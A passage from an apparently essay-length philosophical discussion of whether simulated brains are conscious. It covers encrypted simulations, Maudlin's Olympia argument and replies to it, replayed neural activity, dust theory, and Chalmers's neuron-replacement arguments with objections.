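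Kanai and Ma prove that if a conscious property depends on this kind of organisation, any two systems with the same organisation share the property. They note that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. Anyone who dismisses Ruth because she is "only a simulation" now has to say what structure the computer lacks. Bishop and Nasuto's answer is metabolism. Kanai and Ma do give a reason why the rock isn't running Ruth, one that doesn't involve an observer.

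### A mind that nobody can read

Fully homomorphic encryption, the method that Wegloop and Vach simplified, makes it possible to run a computation that clearly does some work but that no observer can interpret. *Exploring Fully Homomorphic Encryption* gives the example of a company that filters spam out of a customer's emails without being able to read the emails or the verdicts. Mui (2025), in *How To Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials*, describes the aim as a computer that reveals nothing about its data even to someone with full access to the machine.

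A scheme even simpler than the one with prime-number keys works for a single operation, XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The owner encrypts each bit by XORing it with a secret key bit. If the bits are 1 and 0 and the key bits are 1 and 1, the encrypted bits are 0 and 1. A computer without the key XORs the encrypted bits and gets 1. To decrypt this answer, the owner XORs it with the XOR of the two key bits, which is 0, and gets 1, which is correct because the original bits differ.

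Someone who sees only the encrypted bits 0 and 1 can't tell what the computer has worked out, since every possible pair of bits fits some key:

| Key bits | Original bits | Key for the answer | Decrypted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

This trick fails for AND, and a brain simulation needs both operations. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that can handle any computation. Such schemes are also much less ambiguous than the table. Suppose the key is 10,000 bits long and the encrypted state of Ruth's brain is a billion bits long. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ keys, but a billion bits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so nearly all the wrong keys will produce noise. One can get any message by choosing a key only when the key is as long as the message, as it is in the table. The key then holds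 as much information as Ruth does, and it plays the same part as the rule that turned "1" into Alice.

So imagine Ruth's program running under a scheme like Gentry's. She stubs her toe, and the loudspeaker emits a hiss, which the key would turn into "Ow, that hurts." Then somebody loses the key. Scott Aaronson raised the question whether such a simulation is conscious, and jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues step by step that it probably is:

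1. An ordinary computer can be conscious if it runs the right program.
2. Encrypting the program makes no difference while the key is close by, since the encryption is just another layer of software.
3. Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference, and one can repeat this until the key is a light-year away.
4. Destroying a key that is a light-year away makes no difference here and now.

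The dispute so far gives reasons to doubt step 1, and step 2 adds another assumption. jessicata argues that if step 2 were false, we would get something from nothing. A company could encrypt its simulated workers, decrypt their finished work and claim that nobody had experienced doing it. But the argument holds only if such work requires experience, which the sceptics about Ruth deny even for the unencrypted program.

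The experimenter's test supports step 2 better. An engineer without the key can flip the first encrypted bit in the XOR example from 0 to 1, and the decrypted answer changes whichever of the four keys is the right one. She doesn't know whether she has turned a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, but the answer depends on that bit just as it did before encryption. The schemes that can run whole programs also preserve such dependence, or their decrypted results would be wrong. But many different encrypted numbers stand for the same bit, and without the key no one can feasibly tell which numbers belong together. It is debatable whether such a group is one of the machine's "own" states, in Kanai and Ma's sense, because all its members lead to the same decrypted result but have nothing obvious in common in the hardware.

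*Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a message on an email list, asks how an encrypted mind could have access to its own mental states without the key. The question assumes that Ruth would have to read the encrypted numbers, but an ordinary woman doesn't read her neurons either. Each simulated neuron receives encrypted input and produces encrypted output. The program never needs the plain values, so only the people in the office need the key. If the unencrypted Ruth has a point of view, it comes from what her program does, and the encrypted version does that too.

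jessicata finds the result disturbing for another reason. The encrypted Ruth would know that her toe hurts, but someone who knew the position of every particle in the universe couldn't work this out in any reasonable time. jessicata sees three ways to explain this. Minds may go beyond what anyone could efficiently work out from reality as a whole. Or reality may have more computing power than physics does, or contain more information than physics describes. A commenter, J Bostock, finds the first option the most intuitive, and sees no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents easy to compute. That seems right. The product of two enormous prime numbers determines the primes, even if nobody can ever find them. In the same way, the state of the chips could determine whether Ruth is in pain without giving anyone a practical way to find out.

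If Ruth's experience depended on someone being able to interpret the machine, her pain would stop when the slip of paper with the key on it burned in another city, even though the currents in the chips had not changed. It would start again if someone guessed the key. Bishop and Nasuto avoid this result because they think Ruth felt no pain even before anyone encrypted the program, or while the key was in the drawer.

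## A mind computed on paper or replayed from a recording

Ruth's program runs on chips, encrypted or not, but a person with a pencil and enough paper could run it too. In one online thought experiment, a supercomputer simulates the brain of a woman named Simone. When asked whether she still feels conscious, she answers yes. The author was inclined to believe her, but no longer did after imagining doing the same calculations by hand and getting the same "yes".

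The author's version calculates every atom. Even with the fly model's simple rule for neurons, a clerk who takes a minute to advance one neuron by one millisecond would need about 160 million years to simulate one second of a brain with 86 billion neurons.

The author thinks the supercomputer seems convincing because people picture impulses running along glowing neurons, as in an animation. The machine performs a long series of small logical operations that look nothing like a brain, which is obvious when someone does them in pencil. One reader answered that protein blobs passing chemicals to one another would sound no more promising to someone who had never heard of neurons. Another suggested speeding up the scene until Simone could hold a conversation. The clerk would then move too fast to be seen, and an observer would see vast streams of paper splitting and joining. The author later added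 that the argument might have been little more than incredulity.

These replies remove a reason to doubt that Simone feels anything, without giving a reason to believe she does. The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes a similar view in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). He finds it incomprehensible how water pulsing through pipes could produce a toothache, but no more incomprehensible than how impulses in neurons do. He adds that if a man ran a toothache program by hand, the man's own tooth wouldn't hurt, and any toothache would belong to someone else. He also finds a computer that takes one step every thousand years very odd, but he can't turn that oddness into an objection. He still thinks computationalism is false, for a reason unrelated to strange materials.

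### Olympia

Maudlin asks what the laziest machine that could be conscious would look like. He supposes that a certain program, run on certain data, produces an experience such as a toothache. He describes the program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. The tape is a row of water troughs, in which full means 1 and empty means 0. A clockwork machine called Klara runs the program. The argument then goes as follows:

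1. Klara runs the program once on the chosen data, and somebody notes which troughs she visits and what she does to each.
2. The builder puts the troughs in the order of her visits. If she visited one twice, two troughs joined by a pipe take its place.
3. A simple arm now travels along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. It would do the same whatever was in them, so it is only replaying one run.
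4. The builder places a copy of Klara at each trough, with a wooden block holding her gears in the state she had reached at that step. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the water level ever differs from the level in the recorded run, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia.
5. Olympia responds correctly to any data, so she is running the program. If computationalism is true, she has a toothache when she runs on the original data.
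6. On the original data, no float moves and no copy of Klara starts. The arm travels along the row, and that is all that happens.
7. If experience depends on what is physically happening at the time, the idle machinery makes no difference, so the arm would have the toothache without it. But computationalists can't accept this, because the arm alone isn't carrying out any computation worth the name.

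Three claims conflict. The first is that running the right program on the right data is enough for experience. The second is that nothing has experiences unless it carries out some nontrivial computation. The third, which Maudlin calls the supervenience thesis, is that two systems doing exactly the same physical things over a period have the same experiences during it. Maudlin keeps the third and concludes that running a program can't be enough.

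He makes the conflict sharper by letting the chains rust. Olympia repeats the same run many times, and eventually the chains become too weak to pull out the blocks. Each run still goes exactly as before, because nothing in it pulls on the chains. But Olympia can no longer respond correctly to other data, so she isn't running the program, and a computationalist has to say that her toothache has stopped.

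Suppose two perfect scans of a person's brain show the same neurons firing in the same pattern, but between the scans somebody cut a connection that carried no signal during either one. Maudlin says a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious during the first scan but not the second.

Chalmers's conditions for running a program exclude the rock, but they don't answer Maudlin's argument. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin doesn't need rocks to run programs, because he assumes that the right conditions about what a machine would have done can exclude them. Those conditions cause the difficulty, because they make it matter what would have happened on other data, while a toothache seems to depend only on what does happen.

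### Replies to Maudlin

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), the philosopher Valerie Gray Hardcastle thinks Maudlin's argument would rule out too much. She imagines a machine that multiplies two numbers but only ever receives pairs in which one number is zero, so it always outputs zero. To count as a multiplying machine, it needs parts that would handle 3 × 4, but those parts never move. By Maudlin's reasoning, she says, no machine could run a multiplication program, which is absurd.

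Hardcastle concludes that Maudlin has confused having a particular experience with running a program for experience. On her view, having the experience depends only on present activity, while running the program also depends on what the machine would do with other data. This distinction removes the contradiction, but it leads Hardcastle to accept that the arm alone has the experience, though she wouldn't call it a conscious system. She says the same of leaves in her yard, if the wind briefly blew them into an arrangement that mimicked her brain state that morning. Many computationalists adopted conditions on what counts as implementing a program to avoid conclusions like this.

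The comparison with multiplication is also weaker than it looks. Whether something counts as a multiplying machine can reasonably depend on parts that aren't moving, just as a fire engine is still a fire engine while it sits in the station, but it would be strange for the pain of a throbbing tooth to depend on such parts.

Another reply is that Olympia doesn't compute at all. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in Klara's troughs affects what she does, but Olympia's arm fills the third trough because somebody built it to, whatever the first two contain. If this condition is right, Olympia was never running the program on the original data, so a computationalist can deny that she had a toothache without considering her chains.

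In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He describes the difficulty as a mismatch, because experience depends on activity while computation depends on structure. He suggests understanding computation in terms of dispositions. A sugar lump in a dry cupboard is disposed to dissolve, but it dissolves only when it gets wet. If computing is like dissolving, a machine computes when its parts actually respond to one another, and Olympia's arm doesn't respond to anything.

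*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports that Klein has also objected that Olympia is a special kind of oracle machine. An oracle machine gets some of its answers by consulting a source instead of working them out. Olympia's answers come from an earlier run, in which Klara worked them out. If the program ever caused a toothache, it may have done so during that run.

These replies seem to me the best ones, but they change what computationalism says. They make experience depend on which of the machine's parts actually affect one another during the run, rather than on which program describes it. Maudlin wouldn't object much, since he says his argument leaves open whether the silicon brains and water-pipe brains of other thought experiments are conscious, because their parts do affect one another. He also allows that having the right program may be necessary for experience, but not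 that it is sufficient.

*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) considers a less extreme machine than Olympia, a computer that works normally on one input but would need extra machinery, now disconnected, to handle any other. The paper suggests that this "derail-able" computer still carries out a computation, though not the one it carried out before, and that this may be enough for consciousness. On this view, a machine that replays the right activity without checking at every step whether it has gone off course carries out no interesting computation. A computationalist can then let a brain lose a few unused connections without having to accept that a recording is conscious. But a check that never finds a fault can also be idle. If a float would jam the arm when the water was wrong, the jamming mechanism never moves on the original data, and Maudlin can make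 his argument by disabling that mechanism instead. The check has to affect how the machine runs even when nothing is wrong, as it would if the arm could move on only when the water pushed it.

The question is unsettled, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to conscious AI, lists it as a problem for computationalists. It uses Klein's analogy of a videotape of someone's life, which goes through the right sequence of states without computing anything, let alone having a mind. According to the paper, a problem remains even if everyone agrees about the tape, because computation depends on what could have happened and consciousness doesn't seem to.

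### A replay that injects no current

Olympia is such an unusual machine that one may suspect the argument depends on its oddities. The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) described a case with ordinary neurons in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* They imagined recording every neuron in a person's brain during a conscious experience and then playing the recording back into the same neurons. Three years later they simulated a tiny version of this experiment on a computer.

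*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a model network with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light switches on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on only one node, and a single neuron fires. The network stands in for whatever computation the reader thinks is enough for experience, since nobody claims that five neurons see green.

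Gidon and colleagues recorded the voltage of each of the network's five neurons under green light. They then attached a simulated version of the voltage clamp, a common laboratory device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only to correct a difference. They used the recording as the target. When they showed the network red light with the clamp on, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five fired as if the light were green.

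When they showed the network green light with the clamp on, the clamp injected no current, because the neurons were already doing what the recording required, and their activity was the same as with the clamp off. But with the clamp on, the network would have produced the "green" pattern whatever the light, so it was no longer computing anything about colour. Gidon and colleagues conclude that the activity of neurons can stay the same while the computation they carry out changes, which they regard as a challenge to the idea that computation produces consciousness. Living neurons are noisy, so a real clamp would always have to inject some current, but the case is coherent and easier to picture than a row of frozen Klaras.

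Kanai and Ma accept objections like Maudlin's to simpler versions of computationalism. They have a way to exclude Olympia because they require a machine's states to be real physical differences in it. Olympia is in a given state if either its arm is over a certain trough or some copy of Klara has its gears in a certain position, and these conditions have little in common. The clamp is harder for Kanai and Ma to handle, because even an idle clamp changes how the neurons would respond when their experimenter tests them. If experience depends on those responses, switching on the clamp could end an experience without changing what the neurons do.

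The cases come apart if one asks separately whether a machine would have responded correctly to other data, and whether its earlier results cause its later ones:

| Case | Responds correctly to other data | Earlier results cause later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Simone in pencil | Yes | Yes, through the clerk |
| Olympia's arm alone | No | No |
| All of Olympia, on the original data | Yes | No |
| Clamped network, under green light | No | Yes |

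Olympia lacks the original system's causal activity during the run, while the clamped network keeps that activity but could not have responded differently. Someone who thinks experience depends on what causes what during the actual run can say that Olympia feels nothing, and that a brain with a clamp that never intervenes feels whatever it would have felt without one. Neither verdict changes if one of Olympia's chains rusts or if such a clamp is switched on.

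This position requires an account of causation in which one event can cause another that would have happened anyway. In the clamped network, the clamp would have made the second neuron fire even if the first hadn't. We already accept this kind of causation in other cases. For example, if an assassin kills someone while a second assassin stands ready in case the first misses, the first still caused the death.

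### Skipping the steps in between

In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre removes the causal connection between steps in another way. A djinn wants a man to suffer over and over. It believes that the computational equivalent of a thing is as good as the thing, so it simulates the man in pain. To be sure of missing nothing, it uses quantum mechanics to calculate his state one moment at a time, which is exhausting.

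The djinn then remembers a short cut. One can write a quantum state as a sum of states with definite energies, each with a weight that is a complex number. Such a weight works like an arrow turning at a constant rate. For a state of energy E, the weight c at time t is

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−iEt/ħ)

where ħ is a constant of nature. An arrow that turns 30 degrees a second has turned 3,000 degrees after 100 seconds, which is eight full turns and 120 degrees, and nobody has to work out where it was at 99 seconds. After one enormous calculation to find the energy states, the djinn can turn all the arrows and read off the man's state at any time it likes.

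The djinn wonders how many moments it has to calculate for the man to suffer. It asks whether he would suffer a tenth as much if it calculated only a tenth of them, and whether a single moment would be enough if he remembers suffering in it. Perhaps the pain arises during the large calculation that finds the energy states, but that calculation only changes how the problem is written. Or the pain might arise as soon as the djinn chooses the man's starting state and the laws, before any calculation. The djinn then accidentally imagines a slightly different starting state, in which the man is very happy, and worries that it has just created a great deal of happiness.

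The big calculation is unlikely to be where the pain occurs, because the same calculation would serve for the happy man and the suffering one. The energy states depend on the particles and the forces between them, not on how the particles are arranged at the start. The story doesn't make this argument.

Nobody has a formula for Ruth's brain like the one for the two orbiting spheres, but Aguirre's djinn has one for its victim, though it takes an absurd amount of resources. The formula gives the right answers, but it calculates each of the man's states separately from the starting weights, so his state at noon no longer produces his state a second later. People who think a mind's earlier states have to cause its later ones can say that the djinn no longer had a victim once it used the formula. The djinn can't give that answer, because it accepted anything mathematically equivalent.

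### Dust

In the 1994 novel *Permutation City*, Paul Durham experiments on a Copy, a simulation of himself. The computer jumps ahead to the Copy's state ten seconds later, then computes the states in between in reverse order. The Copy notices nothing odd and experiences the ten seconds in the usual order.

*Dust*, a reader's critique, objects that no one could calculate the later state, including its memories of the ten seconds, without calculating the states that produced those memories. Greg Egan, who wrote the novel, agrees that this is almost certainly right. In *The Dust Theory*, his answers to readers (2007, revised 2009), he says he used the scene because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea. In a version that would work, the computer first calculates all the states in some obscure code, then produces them in the ordinary code in any order. A reader told him about Hashlife,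 an algorithm that can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simple computer model made of cells on a grid. Egan doubts that it would save much work in simulating a human body.

He also says that Durham's experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state is the same whatever order the computer calculates its states in, so the Copy would say that everything felt normal even if it had felt nothing.

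Durham reasons that if the order of the states doesn't matter, perhaps their location doesn't either, and perhaps nothing has to calculate them. According to the dust theory, a mind exists wherever its states can be found, even if they are unconnected and scattered through space and time like dust.

In a similar thought experiment, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff had imagined separating a brain's neurons, giving each a cartridge that makes it fire at the right moments, and scattering them across the universe. Maudlin thinks a computationalist can easily reject this case. In an intact brain, one neuron fires because another did, but with the cartridges each would fire regardless of what the others did, so the scattered neurons aren't running the brain's program.

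The same answer seems to work against the dust theory. Egan doesn't find it decisive, because on that theory causation is only correlation between states. But the correlations in dust hold only because somebody has picked out the pieces that match. If an engineer changes one number in Ruth's program, later numbers change too, whereas if she moves one of the chosen specks, nothing happens to the others and she has to look for different specks. A theory that treats these cases as the same leaves out the part of causation that people use in experiments.

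Egan says he doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, though he hasn't seen a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He objects that our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement containing observers existed, far more would surround them with chaos than with a world that follows uniform laws. For example, suppose 100 bits describe what a woman will see through her window in the next second. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns of that length, and in almost all of them the view dissolves into noise. If all of them existed and counted equally, she should expect to see noise instead of the street.

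A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *getting over dust theory* suggests that lawful worlds may contain more observers, so a typical observer would find herself in one. This could answer Egan, but it requires a way to count observers in an infinite amount of dust, and nobody has one. Another argument in the discussion is that we can ignore the theory in practice because nobody can interact with a person whose states are scattered across the universe. That makes her irrelevant to our plans, but it doesn't show that she doesn't exist.

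### Programs that nobody runs

Some people accept every step in a series of substitutions. They start with a running simulation, then replace it with a computer that loads the recorded states from a disk, and then with the same states written as numbers on paper. Next they write down only the first number and the rules, because these determine the rest. Finally they leave out the paper, since the number exists whether or not anybody writes it down.

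The rules and the current state determine the next state, whether or not anyone works it out. In the ring of ten cells, a cell turns on if exactly one of its neighbours was on, so if only cells 3 and 9 are on, the next pattern is cells 2, 4, 8 and 10. That was true before anyone thought of the ring. In the same way, there is already a fact about what Simone would say if somebody ran her program for another hour.

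People who follow the argument this far often appeal to the physicist Max Tegmark. He believes that our universe is a mathematical structure and that every other mathematical structure exists in the same way, in what he calls the Level IV multiverse. If he is right, and if a simulated mind is a mathematical structure that has experiences, then every possible simulated mind already exists. Running one on a computer would not bring it into existence, just as drawing a triangle does not bring triangles into existence.

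Tegmark's view may be true, but this step-by-step argument doesn't support it, because each step assumes that whatever it removes doesn't matter. As one critic observed, replacing a brain with a simulation removes the brain's particular physics, replacing the simulation with a recording removes the ability to respond correctly to other inputs, and replacing the recording with an unwritten number removes the event itself. Any of these could matter to experience. Simone would say yes if someone ran the program, but that is a fact about what the program implies. It doesn't show that she experiences anything when nobody runs it, just as a timetable doesn't show that a train ran.

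### What running the program adds

The parent and child reply implies that Ruth's pain is real in her world, regardless of what happens in the office, but this is hard to maintain when a mind is replayed from a recording.

Suppose the office runs Ruth's town twice. In the first run, the computer calculates everybody. In the second, it calculates her neighbours as before but replays Ruth from a log of the first run. Her neighbours receive the same words and gestures from her, so they do the same things, and her logged responses still match what they do. The described world is the same in both runs, including the state of every neuron in Ruth's brain. If she felt her stubbed toe only in the first run, that difference depends entirely on what the computer in the office did.

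A defender of the label argument can say that there is no difference, because only the described world matters. But a log that nobody plays describes the same world, and so do the starting state and the rules, so on this view nobody needs to run the program. Ruth's pain would have been just as real if nobody had built the computer, and switching it off doesn't spare her any pain. Some people who accept this think that running a program still matters because it makes certain experiences more common, in some sense that affects what one should expect to experience. They then have to explain what counts as running it, which is the same problem that arose with the chips and the log in the office.

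Anyone who thinks the second Ruth feels nothing has to name a physical fact in the host world that makes the difference. The replies to Maudlin suggest one: whether each state causes the next. On that view, "inside" is more than a label for the speaker's location, because whether anyone is inside depends on how the machine works.

On this account, the Simone computed with pencil and paper also has experiences. If somebody alters one figure on the clerk's sheet, the later figures change too, because the clerk reads it and calculates from it. One reader doubted that a person could be as reliable a link as a voltage on a wire, since nobody would follow the rules for so long, but a sufficiently persistent clerk would meet that objection. If the clerk instead copies the next thousand sheets from an earlier run, the marks on the paper are the same as they would have been, but on this account Simone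 feels nothing until the clerk starts calculating again.

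## A brain replaced part by part

The replies to Maudlin describe what a computation would have to be like for anyone to feel pain in it, but they give no reason to think that anyone does. The best-known positive argument starts with a living brain, which everyone agrees can feel pain, and swaps its neurons for chips. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses it to defend the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that if a system has experiences, any other system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same experiences.

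A functional organisation consists of a number of parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the input. Two systems have to match in enough detail to guarantee they would say and do the same things. For a brain, Chalmers thinks matching neuron by neuron is probably enough.

He claims that the principle holds by natural necessity, the way a dropped cup must fall, and not as a truth of logic. One can describe without contradiction a robot that has a human being's organisation and feels nothing, just as one can imagine a world, unlike ours, where dropped cups float. He also says that his arguments fall short of proof and are meant to show how much one has to accept to deny the principle.

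### Fade, vanish or stay

Suppose that silicon can't support experience. Chalmers imagines that he is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that gives the same output as the neuron for every input. Tiny converters translate between the chip's digital signals and the electricity and chemistry of the cells around it.
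2. They replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, so the converters between them can go.
3. They continue until no neurons are left. Chalmers calls the result Robot.
4. The organisation is the same at every stage, so everyone in the series says the same things about the uniforms and the headache.
5. The person at the start has vivid experiences, and Robot, by assumption, has none. So experience either vanishes suddenly somewhere in the series or fades over many steps.
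6. If both are implausible, the assumption was wrong, and Robot's experiences are as vivid as the original person's.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron out of 86 billion would switch off everything the person sees, hears and feels, and restoring that neuron could switch it back on. Chalmers thinks this would be a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any other that we know of, and that its location in the series of replacements would be arbitrary.

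If experience faded during the replacement, someone halfway through would have only faint experiences. Chalmers calls this person Joe. Where the original person sees bright red, Joe sees tepid pink. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as a very mild twinge. But he still praises the vivid colours and complains about the noise. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

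When experience fades in ordinary life, abilities fade with it. People falling asleep don't believe they are wide awake, and dogs, which see fewer colours than we do, can't tell as many apart. Some blind patients insist they can see, but Chalmers says that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

Some philosophers have tried to make sudden vanishing more plausible. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez, who let H stand for the vividness of an experience and L for a quantity that depends on the number of active neurons. They suppose that H changes over time according to

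dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. This happens when H = 0, and it can also happen when L + H² − H⁴ = 0. The larger solution of the second equation is H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L)) / 2, which has no real value once L is below −0.25. A person who starts with vivid experiences therefore ends up at these levels as L falls:

| L | Vividness H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
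| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

A tiny final change in L ends an experience that was still fairly vivid. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness follows such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value as it falls to zero, and that the equation doesn't determine how long this takes. In the table, vividness also falls by nearly 30% before the collapse. If people's reports stay the same throughout, some of them are already overrating their experiences, which the proposal was supposed to avoid.

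### Searle's patient

In 1992, Searle discussed the replacement of neurons. In one outcome he considered, the patient's experience fades to nothing while her behaviour stays normal, but she notices the change. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, doctors hold up a red object and ask her what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, outside her control, "I see a red object in front of me."

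Unlike Joe, who is mistaken about his experiences, this patient knows the truth about hers but can't say it. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could be having these thoughts. Her remaining neurons are working exactly as they would have without the operation, when they would have supported her usual beliefs, and Searle surely wouldn't attribute the horror to the chips. She can't have gone from enjoying the game to thinking "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain is working.

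This reply answers the case of the trapped patient, but Searle could drop that case and say that experience fades without anyone noticing, as it does for Joe. Searle also considered a case in which the chips slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers says this case is irrelevant to his principle, because chips that paralyse her haven't reproduced the organisation of her brain.

It is less clear that Joe is impossible. Chalmers says nothing is wrong with Joe's thinking, because it has the same organisation as a healthy person's. Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that this begs the question. If experience depends on neurons, Joe's ability to observe his own experiences has broken down, and defining a breakdown as a change in organisation doesn't rule this out. Chalmers's evidence that clear-headed people are roughly right about their experiences also comes only from people with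 no chips in their brains.

### A switch in the head

If the fading argument works, Robot has experiences, but they might be different from ours. Perhaps Robot sees blue where a human sees red. The people in between might then see various shades of purple, and none of them would have to be badly mistaken, since the colours they saw could be as intense and varied as anyone's. Chalmers has another argument, called dancing qualia, to rule this out.

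The replacement can be divided into ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. If, for illustration, red and blue are 100 units apart and people can easily notice a difference of five, at least one stage must shift the person's experience by ten units or more, because the ten stages together must add up to 100. At that stage, replacing a tenth of the brain makes a noticeable difference to what the person sees.

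Suppose the surgeons leave the neurons for that stage in place and install the chips beside them as a backup. A switch connects either the neurons or the chips to the rest of the brain. The person looks at an apple while somebody flips the switch back and forth. If experience depends on the material, the apple looks red, then blue, then red again. But his brain's organisation stays the same, so he doesn't flinch, frown or lose the thread of his conversation. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that Joe could be wrong about his faded colours, and even harder to believe that someone paying full attention could miss this change.

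He accepts that surgeons might in principle perform the experiment, but sees no point in it, because we already know that the person would report a constant red. He also warns that if such changes could happen unnoticed, they might be happening to us now, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same job.

The dancing qualia argument leaves some gaps. If the whole difference between human and silicon colours were only nine or ten barely distinguishable shades, no single stage would produce a change anyone could notice. Chips that ran much faster or slower than neurons couldn't simply be switched in, though Chalmers says one could use a version that ran at the brain's speed. He thinks these gaps are too small to help his opponents much. He originally considered dancing qualia the stronger argument, but according to Mogensen he now thinks the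 fading qualia argument is stronger.

### The same film in a different format

In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2014) takes a position between Searle's and that of the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, who expected experience to survive the replacement unchanged. Özkural thinks a simulated brain probably has experiences, but with a different "texture", because different physical events produce them. Özkural compares this to transferring a 35 mm film to a digital format, which keeps the pictures but changes the medium.

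According to Özkural, the simulation would say that nothing had changed. Remembering something puts the brain back into roughly the state it was in at the time. The simulation can do this only in its own texture, so it has no memory of how things felt to the original brain. This also suggests a reply to the dancing argument. When the switch is flipped, the person's memory of the apple a moment ago turns blue as well, so he has nothing to compare the new colour with. That explains why he wouldn't notice, but then we can't use memory to check whether our experiences have changed, even in the last second. It becomes a serious possibility that they are changing all the time, as Chalmers worries.

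Özkural cites anaesthetics and psychedelic drugs as evidence that chemistry may be part of experience, so a device that copied every electrical signal in a brain might still miss something. But these drugs also change what people say and do, so a chip that didn't respond to them wouldn't have the same input-output behaviour as a neuron. A good chip would therefore have to take account of chemistry, but it remains an open question whether chemistry adds anything to experience beyond its effects on behaviour and thought.

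Özkural also argues that if mental states are physical states, a significant physical change must bring some mental change. This doesn't follow, because pain could be a physical state that doesn't include every physical detail of the brain. Even Özkural doubts that the mitochondria, which supply neurons with energy, contribute anything to what we feel. Whether replacing a part changes experience therefore depends on which physical details experience includes. If experience lies in the brain's electromagnetic field, for example, Özkural thinks a device that accurately copied the neurons' signals might reproduce it perfectly.

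### From bronze to gold

Mogensen offers opponents of the fading argument a way to deny that Robot has experiences without accepting that experience vanishes suddenly or that Joe is massively mistaken. Suppose someone replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else.

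Perhaps a vivid experience of the game is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as a bronze statue is a certain shape in bronze. As chips replace the neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity, but it never becomes the pattern for a duller experience. So there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely doesn't have a different one, such as seeing tepid pink and calling it red. Nobody in the series is definitely conscious and badly wrong about what they are experiencing.

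The case is harder if the surgeons replace all the neurons that handle vision before any others. It then seems that Joe would hear the crowd normally but see nothing, while still praising the uniforms. Mogensen answers that experience may be holistic, meaning that hearing is conscious only as part of a pattern of activity that spans the brain. If it is unclear whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity, it is just as unclear whether Joe hears anything. Someone who loses the visual part of the brain to an injury is different, because the remaining pattern is ordinary brain activity that contains no visual information.

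Both assumptions are controversial. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether someone is having an experience. Mogensen replies that life evolved in small steps from single cells to human beings, so it is also hard to believe that there was a first conscious animal with a completely unconscious parent. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, so he can't easily object to that assumption.

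Mogensen's reply shows that one can consistently deny that chips have experiences, but it gives no reason to do so. It will appeal mainly to people who already think experience is by nature an activity of brains or living things. Seth (2025) argues for a view of this kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, claiming that consciousness depends on our being living organisms.

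### Whether a chip could do the job

The replacement argument needs chips that can do everything a neuron does. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, a 2022 paper by Cao, argues that a thing's function limits what it can be made of, and that neurons do much more than fire or stay silent. They respond to a variety of chemical signals, rebuild their own connections and interact with cells that aren't neurons. The Usnea cells, which the fly model got wrong, are a small example because they seem to work through peptides. To replace one of them in a living fly, a chip would have to release real peptides in the right places, not just calculate the amounts. A device that could do everything a neuron does might have to be very much like a living cell.

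Chalmers answers that his principle covers only systems that share a brain's organisation. If no silicon system can share it, the principle is still true but applies to no silicon system. Mogensen agrees that the two views are compatible. However, this defence makes the principle much less useful for working out whether machines can feel.

A replacement part presumably doesn't have to match the original perfectly. *We are not living in a simulation* points out that if the tiniest physical details mattered, changing the room's temperature by a hundredth of a degree would profoundly affect our state of mind. But the details that do matter could be too fine, or too closely tied to living chemistry, for a chip to reproduce.

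In one way the objection is less of a problem for Ruth, because her simulated neurons exchange simulated peptides and the program only has to calculate the right values. But Chalmers's argument moves from a living brain to a machine through people like Joe, whose brains combine neurons and chips. If nobody could build such a brain even in principle, the argument lacks the cases it needs to connect Ruth with the woman she is modelled on.

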